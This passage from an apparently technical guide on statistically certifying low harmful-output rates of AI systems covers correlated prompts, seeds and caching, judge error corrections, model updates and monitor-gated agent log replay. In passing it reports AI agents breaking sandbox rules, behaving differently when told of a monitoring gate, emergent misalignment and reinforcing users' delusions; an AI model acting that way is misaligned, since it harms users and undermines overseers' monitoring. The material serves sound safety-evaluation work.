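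Bay and Yearick found much higher correlations for maths problems, between 0.41 and 0.61. They used earlier records in which two Llama models had answered each problem 10,000 times. With correlations that high, 10,000 answers to one problem were worth only about two independent answers for estimating a benchmark average.

Prompts don't have to be identical to be correlated. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school maths templates into many problems by changing the names and numbers. Qiu kept the total at 100 problems, with 16 answers to each from a small maths model, and varied the number of templates. The nominal 95% intervals ignored the shared templates:

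| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary interval | Coverage after resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide while the actual spread of the estimates more than tripled. Coverage started above 95% because the 100 templates were drawn without replacement from a benchmark of only 250. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, so ten versions of one template gave about as much information as 1.3 independent problems.

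In contrast, Qiu found a correlation of just 0.037 between coding tasks from the same software repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 repositories. About two-thirds of that correlation seems to come from some repositories having harder tasks than others. Safety prompts could be like either benchmark, but a set of jailbreaks made by inserting different requests into the same few templates looks more like GSM-Symbolic.

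Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted each prompt in security tests to a vector and grouped prompts whose vectors were close, so no one had to label the groups first. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. But the number of groups depends partly on the method, and prompts with similar wording don't necessarily fail together.

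Using the same prompts helps when comparing two models, because an unusually hard prompt affects both and much of its effect cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt and notes that the usual design-effect correction would go in the wrong direction there. Miller recommends analysing paired differences for the same reason. This cancellation doesn't occur when certifying a single system, so an unlucky choice of prompts still affects the estimated rate.

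### Statistical corrections

If a test produces a reasonable number of failures, there are several ways to allow for shared prompts, of which Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds the product of the deviations from the mean for every pair of answers in the same group. If grouped answers tend to score high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error increases. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages.

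The cluster bootstrap does a similar job by resampling whole groups. A tester with 50 prompts draws 50 from the list with replacement, keeps all the runs of each, calculates the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on the choice of prompts. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* applied both this method and a design-effect correction to one comparison, and only one of the two intervals included zero. The paper relies on the bootstrap because it recalculates the statistic itself instead of rescaling a variance.

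Both methods need many groups. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites about 50 as a standard minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal 5% error rate have an actual error rate of 8% to 12%. In Qiu's experiment, resampling ten templates gave 85% coverage. For the coding tasks, resampling repositories gave 91% coverage with eight repositories, 53% with two and zero with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

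Hierarchical models jointly estimate the variation between prompts and between runs. The NIST researchers use a generalized linear mixed model, in which each question has its own difficulty drawn from a common distribution. They tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods. However, it requires extra assumptions about the distribution of difficulty.

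Llewellyn and colleagues use a different kind of hierarchical model, with one failure rate for each group of similar prompts. For one security test of a small model, the ordinary interval for the attack success rate was 22% to 40%, while theirs was 24% to 28%. A narrower interval seems odd for a model that allows for dependence, but their calculation averages the rates of the groups already in the benchmark, so it leaves out uncertainty about groups that the benchmark lacks. This makes it better suited to estimating the rate for a fixed set of prompts than for a wider population.

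**None of these corrections works well when nothing fails.** If all the scores are 0, every deviation from the mean is 0, and so is the clustered standard error. Every bootstrap resample also has a failure rate of 0. Both methods therefore give an interval of zero width, as the Wald interval does. A hierarchical model can still return an upper limit, but the limit depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about the variation between prompts.

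We can't estimate ρ from a clean test either, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Kaur's reporting template includes ρ "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", and after a clean run only the upper bound is possible. Bay and Yearick advise setting an estimate of ρ to zero if it comes out negative, which can happen when most problems are always or never solved. This is reasonable for estimating a maths score, but in a safety test it would mean assuming full independence when the data provide the least evidence about it.

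Testers can estimate ρ from other data instead. Qiu estimated it on a separate pilot sample and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated maths sets. Qiu recommends using a pilot with at least 15 sources, or the results of earlier systems on the same tasks. Safety testers could estimate ρ from an older model that failed more often, though Qiu warns that ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

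The same correction did much worse for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, coverage was only 76%. A zero-failure test also depends on whether an event happens at least once, so Qiu's good results for average scores may not apply to it.

### Counting prompts instead of runs

A simpler method needs no estimate of ρ. Testers count a prompt as failed if any of its runs fails, then apply the exact bound to the number of failed prompts. The chance that a prompt fails at least once is never lower than its chance of failing on a single run, so an upper bound on the share of prompts that fail is also an upper bound on the harmful-output rate, as long as the testers drew the prompts independently. The plans that allow failures still work, such as 473 prompts with at most one failed prompt.

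*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated topics, and it treats each prompt and all the answers to it as one unit. In one experiment, a change to the training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across 83 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, the exact upper bound on the misalignment rate would be 3.5%, no matter how many answers the model gave to each. Certifying a 1% threshold would require more prompts.

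The upper limit on a harmful-output rate can depend heavily on whether prompts or responses are counted as trials. The Claude 2 model card reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled for each. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the 95% interval's upper limit of 3.1% for prompts is also a cautious limit for responses. Treating the result as four harmful responses out of 1,640 independent ones would give an upper limit of about 0.6%. But Kaur notes that for one flagged prompt the model gave a bad answer in about half of its samples. This is strong correlation between responses to the same prompt, and it suggests that more than four responses were harmful.

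If testers count prompts rather than runs as trials, reruns make the test harder to pass. Suppose a system has a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, with ρ = 0.2 and rates that follow a beta distribution across prompts. It passes a zero-failure test of 299 prompts 74% of the time if testers run each prompt once, but only 20% of the time if they run each ten times. Reruns give bad prompts more chances to fail, while extra clean runs don't increase the sample size. Testers who plan to count prompts should therefore run each one once and save the reruns for a pilot.

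The unit also has to be whatever the testers drew independently. If they picked 30 jailbreak templates at random and wrote ten prompts from each, they have 30 independent units, not 300. With no failures, the exact upper bound is 9.5%, compared with 1.0% for 300 independent prompts. The same problem affects repeated verdicts on one output. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts from one AI judge gave less information than two independent verdicts would.

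## Can the sampling set-up or the judge distort the count?

Both can distort the count. If a server returns the same stored answer every time a prompt is run, 300 recorded runs are 300 copies of one run. If the judge misses a fifth of the harmful outputs, an upper bound of 1% on the rate of flagged outputs only limits the rate of harmful outputs to 1.25%.

### Seeds and stored answers

The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers the software uses to draw tokens, so two runs with the same prompt, settings and seed give the same answer, apart from rounding effects. A tester who runs a prompt 100 times with the seed set to 42 each time, so that others can reproduce the test, therefore has one trial rather than 100. Using and recording a different seed for each run keeps the test reproducible without repeating the same random numbers.

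Using one seed for many prompts is a subtler mistake. Suppose the model has a 1% chance on every prompt of opening with a token that leads to a harmful answer, and the same random number decides the choice each time. The token then comes up on every prompt or on none, so the system produces no harmful answers on 299 prompts 99% of the time, instead of the 5% expected with separate seeds. Real prompts have different probabilities, which would weaken the effect, but separate seeds avoid it without requiring more samples.

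A response cache stores finished answers and returns them when an identical request arrives, so repeating a prompt doesn't produce a new sample. Developers often add one to test scripts to save money. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because it stores only the model's intermediate calculations for the prompt and the software still draws a new answer.

### Why temperature zero still varies

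Reruns at temperature zero produce nearly the same text, but not always identical text. Larsen found that all five seeds gave identical text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its GPU programs add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores when the server is more or less busy.

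Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers all had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". With GPU programs that order their sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these programs took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

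The 80 answers can't be treated as 80 samples from the model's output distribution, because rounding can only decide between tokens that are almost tied for the top score. In the earlier example, the refusal token scores 4 points higher than the harmful one, which has a 1.8% chance at temperature 1. Ordinary rounding errors are far too small to close that gap, so the tester couldn't estimate the 1.8% even from a million reruns at temperature zero. Runs sent at the same moment also share the same server load, so their rounding effects aren't independent.

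If the deployed system runs at temperature zero, testers should do the same and run each prompt once. The hardware is then part of the system under test. Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that changing the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version can change the responses significantly. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

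### When test settings differ from deployed ones

Larsen measured how often the label of a harmful prompt changed between five seeds at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

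The changes were concentrated in certain topics. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs had the same label, which was true of 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material and none of the 15 self-harm requests. If customers use a system at temperature 1.0, a tester who runs it at temperature zero will therefore miss more variation in some harm categories than in others.

Top-p sampling, a less familiar setting, can matter just as much. It keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. In the example above, the refusal token has 98.2% of the probability, so setting top-p to 0.9 leaves only that token, and the harmful token's chance falls from 1.8% to zero. A test that finds no harmful outputs with top-p at 0.9 doesn't support a claim about a deployment without that setting.

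Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful if any part of it is. Under that definition, raising the length limit can only raise the harmful-output rate or leave it unchanged. Larsen cut answers off at 512 tokens and used no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which is reasonable for research on seeds but would be a poor match for most products.

### Agents that share memory or files

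An agent can make changes in one episode that affect later ones. Suppose 299 episodes share a notes file. In the first, the agent refuses a dangerous request and writes down that users aren't allowed to ask for this. If the agent reads the note in every later episode and refuses because of it, the test has recorded one decision 299 times. An early failure can spread in the same way. The agent might also change a password in one episode and lose access in later ones to an account it would have misused.

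Testers can prevent this by restoring files, memory, accounts and databases to the same snapshot before each episode. But if the deployed agent keeps its memory for months, resetting it before each episode tests a different system. Each independent sample is then a whole history, such as a simulated month of work, and a zero-failure test at 1% needs 299 histories. The certificate would cover the share of months with a harmful action, not the share of tasks.

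### Checking for copies

Counting distinct outputs is the easiest check. At temperature 1, a hundred long answers to the same prompt should nearly all differ. If they don't, the likely cause is a fixed seed or a cache. Short refusals, however, repeat naturally. If the server reports token probabilities that reflect the sampling settings, testers can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. A refusal with a probability of 30% should make up about 30 of 100 reruns, not all 100.

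Deleting duplicate answers would inflate the failure rate, because refusals repeat more than long harmful answers do. It is better to find the cause of the duplicates and rerun the test. Response times can help reveal caching, since a cached answer usually comes back much faster. For agents, testers can run the episodes in random order and check whether failures cluster in time.

### How judge errors change the rate

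Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge flags a share sp of all outputs correctly and f(1 − p) wrongly, so the observed rate is

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. Then q = 0.8p, so an upper bound of 1% on q allows p to be as high as 1%/0.8 = 1.25%. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 9.1% chance of passing a 299-run test. To bring that chance back down to 5%, testers have to show q is below 0.8%, which takes 373 clean runs.

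False positives distort the count more when failures are rare. If the judge's false-positive rate f is 1%, it still flags 1% of runs from a system that never produces a harmful output. In a 2,995-run test for a threshold of 1 in 1,000, that is about 30 flags when the plan allows none. More runs only bring the observed rate closer to 1%, so testers can't certify this threshold from raw labels however safe the system is.

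A judge can be accurate enough to measure a high rate but not to certify a low one. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared judge labels with those of human raters and found only 3 and 1 false positives in 200 trials for the two judges checked. The judging missed many more true cases, so the paper says its headline figure of 10.91% should be read as "at least 10.91%". That reading is fair for a rate near 11%, but if the true rate were 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about five times as many false positives as true cases.

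Choosing a different judge can also change the count considerably. Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. They agreed on 89.1% of them, but Llama labelled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance with the harmful request, while Claude labelled 8.3%, nearly 50% more.

### Correcting with human labels

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

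p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Testers estimate the judge's sensitivity (s) and false-positive rate (f) by having people label a sample of outputs that the judge has also labelled. For example, if the judge flags 2% of outputs, with s = 80% and f = 1%, the corrected harmful-output rate is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.27%.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed boundaries under pressure to reach a goal, relies less on this correction. Software checks for the violations it can verify mechanically, and the judge's verdicts add to that count. Because the judge flags too much, the paper also reports a corrected rate, but only as a sensitivity analysis. When a judge flags too much, the uncorrected rate is usually safer to use for a certificate.

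The formula fails when the judge flags nothing. With q = 0, it gives a negative rate if f is above zero, and exactly zero if f is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper about judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that a 0% rate from a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human data. That is right if nobody knows s, because a judge that never flags anything would also report 0%. If human labels establish that s is at least 20%, a clean result does bound the true rate, but certifying that the rate is below 1% then requires 1,497 clean verdicts.

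The estimates of s and f are themselves uncertain, and a bound has to allow for this. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the threshold θ into the rate at which the judge would flag a system exactly at the threshold:

θ′ = f + (s − f)θ

The system passes if the observed rate is below

θ′ − 1.645 · √( θ′(1 − θ′)/n + θ² · s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ )

Here n is the number of judged runs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled sample. The three terms under the square root are the variances due to the judged runs, the estimate of s and the estimate of f.

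Take a 1% threshold, s = 80%, f = 1%, 10,000 judged runs, and human labels on 100 harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones. Then θ′ is 1.79% and the pass mark is 1.23%. The judge would flag 1% of a perfect system's outputs, so a system needs a true rate of about 0.3% to have an even chance of passing. Uncertainty about f accounts for 83% of the variance, so even unlimited judged runs would raise the pass mark only to 1.27%.

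With the same human labels, the pass mark for a 0.1% threshold is well below 1%, so even a perfect system would probably fail. Giving a perfect system an even chance of passing would require human labels on about 43,000 harmless outputs, plus unlimited judged runs. People could instead label 2,995 runs themselves, without the judge.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when, in large samples, the judge makes a safe system more likely to pass than the human labels alone would:

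(s − f)² > [ θ² · s(1 − s)/p + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

One of their simulations used a threshold of 25%. At that threshold, with a true rate of 20%, the judge in the example is worth using because the left side, 0.62, is larger than the right side, 0.36. With a threshold of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the right side is 2.6, so the judge makes the test worse.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the method kept false certification at about the intended 5%. Its guarantee is weaker for rare failures. The theorem limits false certification to 5% plus error terms that shrink only with the square root of the sample sizes. Like the Wald interval, the method also estimates zero variance when an observed proportion is 0% or 100%. For example, if the human-labelled sample has five harmful outputs, a judge with 80% sensitivity has a 33% chance of catching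 all five, and s would then be estimated as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Feng and colleagues note that the normal approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds there.

### Estimating the rate and the judge's errors together

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, s and f by constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the values that together make all the human and judge labels most likely, and it restricts s and f to plausible ranges to keep the estimates from becoming absurd when there are few human labels. An earlier version for workshops at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, took the ranges from outside knowledge about the judge. The later version calculates them from the human labels,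 as 75% Bayesian intervals.

The method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best alternatives on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating s and f separately in each group lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues also show that if the assumed value of f is slightly wrong, the bias in the estimated rate is (1 − p)/p times as large as the bias from an equal error in s, or 99 times as large at a true rate of 1%. More data doesn't remove this bias, so if the ranges exclude the true value, the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. A 75% interval will exclude the true value fairly often. Using such ranges can still make sense for someone who wants the best estimate of a failure rate, but a certificate needs an upper bound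 with known coverage, and the reported gains are in the accuracy of the estimate.

### Reading the flagged outputs

For rare failures, a simpler approach is to have people read every output the judge flags. If the readers are accurate, this removes the false positives and leaves missed cases as the only judge error. At a threshold of 0.1% with s = 80% and f = 1%, a safe system needs 3,744 runs with no confirmed failure, and people read only about 37 flagged outputs.

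The tester can then account for uncertainty about s by using a lower bound on it. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 known harmful outputs. The tester can split the 5% error level equally between the bound on s and the test itself. The exact 97.5% lower bound on s is 70.8%, so for a 1% threshold the test has to show that the rate of confirmed failures is below 0.708%. That takes 520 clean runs, compared with 373 if s were known to be 80%. A 0.1% threshold takes about 5,200 clean runs, with about 52 flagged outputs to read.

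Finding the 100 harmful outputs is the hard part. A system that fails 0.1% of the time produces that many in about 100,000 runs, and people would have to read all 100,000 outputs to find the harmful ones the judge misses. Testers will probably take examples from older models or from deliberate attacks instead. If those examples are more blatant than the tested system's own failures, the estimate of s will be too high and the upper bound will be too low.

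### Asking the judge again

Judges' verdicts also vary randomly. Among prompts whose five responses were identical, Larsen found that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts and 1 of 643 Llama prompts. One apparent remedy is to collect several verdicts on each output and take the majority.

Repeating a judge's verdict on the same item helps much less than the number of verdicts suggests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models, with ten verdicts on each item under each of three prompts. On the main benchmark, the intraclass correlation between verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The judges were checking whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, so the figures for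 harm could differ.

The paper also simulated a judge that wrongly accepts 15% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If its verdicts were independent, a majority vote of ten would be right 99.6% of the time, compared with 86.3% for a single verdict. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority was right 88.5% of the time, and with 0.9 it was no better than a single verdict.

Some statistical models use the pattern of repeated verdicts to estimate a judge's error rates without human labels. When one such model assumed that the verdicts were independent, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong acceptances missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. Allowing for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the main benchmark but made the intervals about twelve times wider. Human labels on a tenth of the items did more to improve the estimated share of correct answers,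 cutting its average error from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points for judges that were better than chance. A random sample of labels would have helped somewhat less, because the researchers chose labelled items that matched the true proportions of correct and incorrect answers.

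## Does the bound still hold after the model is updated?

An upper confidence bound applies only to the system that produced the runs, because the binomial model assumes that every run has the same failure probability p. A new model version, system prompt, safety filter, tool or rule for routing requests can change p. After such an update, the earlier runs provide no direct evidence about the new system's failure rate.

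Suppose testers plan 299 runs to certify a 1% threshold, the developer updates the model after the first 200, and no run fails. The 99 runs of the new version give an exact 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/99) = 3.0%, which is too high to certify it at 1%. If the old version never fails and the new one fails in exactly 1% of runs, a test that pools all 299 runs passes 37% of the time.

The pooled runs do support a weaker claim. By the earlier inequality for prompts with unequal rates, 299 clean runs put an upper bound of 1% on the average rate, (200 · p_old + 99 · p_new)/299. But customers use only the new version, and if the old version never fails, the new version's rate can be as high as 3.02% when the average is 1%.

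### Announced and silent updates

Providers release many updates under a new version name or date, so it is clear that the old certificate doesn't cover them. If a provider updates the system silently, without changing its name, users may not know that the certificate no longer covers it.

The best-known early evidence of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the announced March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 directly answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. Both models are now outdated, but the results are a reason not to assume that an update makes a model safer.

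Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that gpt-5-chat-latest behaved very differently in August and October 2025. They ran 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In October, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much positive behaviour, such as pushing back, as negative behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. Benchmark results from August, for the same 14 opening prompts, had shown roughly the reverse. Fourteen prompts are too few to measure a rate precisely, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI can point a name ending in "latest" to a new version at any time, so a certificate that gives only that name doesn't identify a fixed system.

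A system's outputs can change without notice even when the model itself stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with modified system prompts on X. It also cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Suppose a fault of that size raised the harmful-output rate on the affected requests from 0.1% to 10%. The overall rate would then be 0.84 × 0.1% + 0.16 × 10% = 1.68%, well above a 1% threshold, although most users would notice nothing.

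### Detecting a changed model from outside

Detecting that a model has changed often costs outsiders far less than measuring its failure rate. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses through which software reaches a model) from ten providers every hour, over more than four months in total. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-request windows and flagged only large shifts.

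They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a certificate has a 19% chance of being out of date after 90 days and a 58% chance after a year. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, OpenAI's result is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. When the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

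Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned log probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost tied at temperature 0, so rounding determines which one the model outputs. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to return sometimes one token and sometimes the other starts returning only one.

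The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five such prompts on each, and found lasting changes at eight. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes: it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring by this method would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

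Customers who buy access through a reseller also risk being served a cheaper model than the one advertised. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the reseller's endpoint to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, 250 times in all, and compare its choices with those from the official endpoint. The test had high detection rates across 240 pairs of advertised and substituted models, and cost less than five cents per audit on the four models they priced. A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also trigger an alarm, even when the model is the same. Although unhelpful for catching fraud, these alarms are useful for checking a certificate because p depends on those settings too.

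A dishonest reseller could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this problem for any audit that relies on specially constructed queries. *You've Changed* (2025) instead detects changes from fairly generic generated text, though it argues that providers should document every change so that nobody needs such a test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues use the safety questions themselves. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and showed that it can detect when the model behind an interface has changed.

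An alarm from most of these methods doesn't show whether the harmful-output rate rose or fell. The rate can also change without an alarm, because a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests would leave the response to "x" unchanged.

The effect of an update can also depend on the settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Passing a retest with reasoning on therefore doesn't establish that the bound holds for a deployment with reasoning off.

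### Can old evidence be carried over?

Old runs can still help if testers can limit how much harm the update added. Imagine sending the same prompt to both versions. If the new version's output is harmful, either the old version's output was harmful too, or the update turned a harmless output into a harmful one. Let d be the probability of that second event. Then

p_new = P(both outputs harmful) + d ≤ p_old + d

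because both outputs can't be harmful more often than the old one is.

Testers know neither p_old nor d, so they need an upper bound on each, and the two bounds must share the 5% error level. The table gives each bound 2.5% and assumes nothing fails. A replay means running the new version on a prompt the old version also answered.

| Clean runs of the old version | Upper bound on p_old | Room left for d at a 1% threshold | Clean replays needed |
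|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1.23% | none | no number is enough |
| 500 | 0.74% | 0.26% | 1,391 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.63% | 583 |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.96% | 382 |

Testing the new version from scratch takes 299 runs, fewer than any row of the table. The original 299-run test used the whole 5% on p_old, leaving none for d. Splitting the 5% unevenly between p_old and d can reduce the number of replays, but never below 299. Each replay is a run of the new version, so 299 clean replays on properly sampled prompts would certify it without the old data.

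The inequality saves runs only when testers can limit d in some other way. If a stricter filter only replaces some outputs with harmless refusals, d is zero and the old bound carries over. If a new tool can affect only 0.2% of requests, d is at most 0.2%, and 373 clean runs of the old version are enough to bring the total below 1%. But developers usually describe a new tool in the system prompt, which can change the answers to all the other requests.

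Replays can also exaggerate the effect of an update. If testers run an unchanged model twice on each prompt with fresh random numbers, d equals (1 − ρ) · p(1 − p), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. With p = 0.5% and ρ = 0.2, d is 0.4%.

Kaplan measures this kind of noise with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. When a comparison finds no change, he also reports how large a change it could have missed. His method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. That is useful for finding drift in a model's general behaviour, but too coarse to show that a harmful-output rate certified below 1% is still below 1% after an update.

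**Bayesian discounting** counts each old run as a fraction of a new one. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For clean runs, the likelihood (1 − p)^n becomes (1 − p)^(a₀n), so 200 old runs at a₀ = 0.5 count as 100. Suppose the old version has completed 200 runs without a failure:

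| Use of the 200 old runs | What it assumes | New clean runs needed | Chance that a new version at exactly 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them fully | The update left p unchanged | 99 | 37% |
| Count them at half weight, uniform prior | The chosen discount reflects how similar the versions are | 198 | 13.7% |
| Ignore them | Nothing about the old version | 299 | 4.95% |

As with imaginary runs added to a prior, the result depends on assuming that the versions are similar, which the old runs can't confirm. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) links the amount of borrowing directly to the increase in the false-positive rate, so analysts can cap the increase beforehand. A certificate based on the middle row should report the 13.7%, because readers will otherwise assume 5%.

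Developers may feel sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study this situation and warn that arguments from older systems, long used for hardware, are harder to apply to software. Any doubt about the improvement adds to the doubt about the old version:

P(p_new ≥ θ) ≤ P(p_old ≥ θ) + P(p_new > p_old)

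Someone who is 95% sure that the old version met the threshold, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, can guarantee only 85% confidence that the new one meets it. At a 1% threshold, a fresh test takes so few runs that arguing from the old result is rarely worthwhile. Such arguments are more useful at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, where a fresh test takes 29,956 runs.

### Replaying an agent's logs

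The October 2026 paper *agent-risk* shows how to reuse old evidence when an update affects only some episodes. In the paper's setup, agents propose commands one at a time. A second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each command, and a gate uses the score to decide whether to run the command, stop the episode, or refuse the command and let the agent try again. The organisation has logs from a period when the gate ran every command, and wants to know how much harm a stricter gate would allow.

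Testers apply the new gate to each logged episode until it first makes a different decision. There are three possible results:

- If the new gate never disagrees with the old one, the logged outcome stands.
- If it would have stopped the episode, testers count any harm before the stop and apply a value that the organisation declared beforehand for what follows.
- If it would have refused a command and let the agent continue, the log can't show what happens next. Testers restore a saved copy of the agent's environment from that moment and run only the rest of the episode.

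If the method's assumptions hold, each completed episode is a valid sample from the changed system, so testers can apply the exact bound to all the episodes together without splitting the error level. The assumptions are that episodes are independent, that restored episodes behave like live ones, and that only the gate has changed. A silent model update would break the last assumption. The agent also must not know about the new gate. When the researchers announced a gate in the prompt, the share of episodes that it stopped rose by 7 percentage points.

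The main experiment used 7,200 logged episodes of a Qwen model working in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer. Harm meant breaking the sandbox's rules. The organisation would approve a gate if the 95% upper bound on the harm rate was at most 25% and the 95% lower bound on the task success rate was at least 37%.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate refuses a command | 14% | 41% |
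| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning those episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, from reruns and from live tests | reject | approve |

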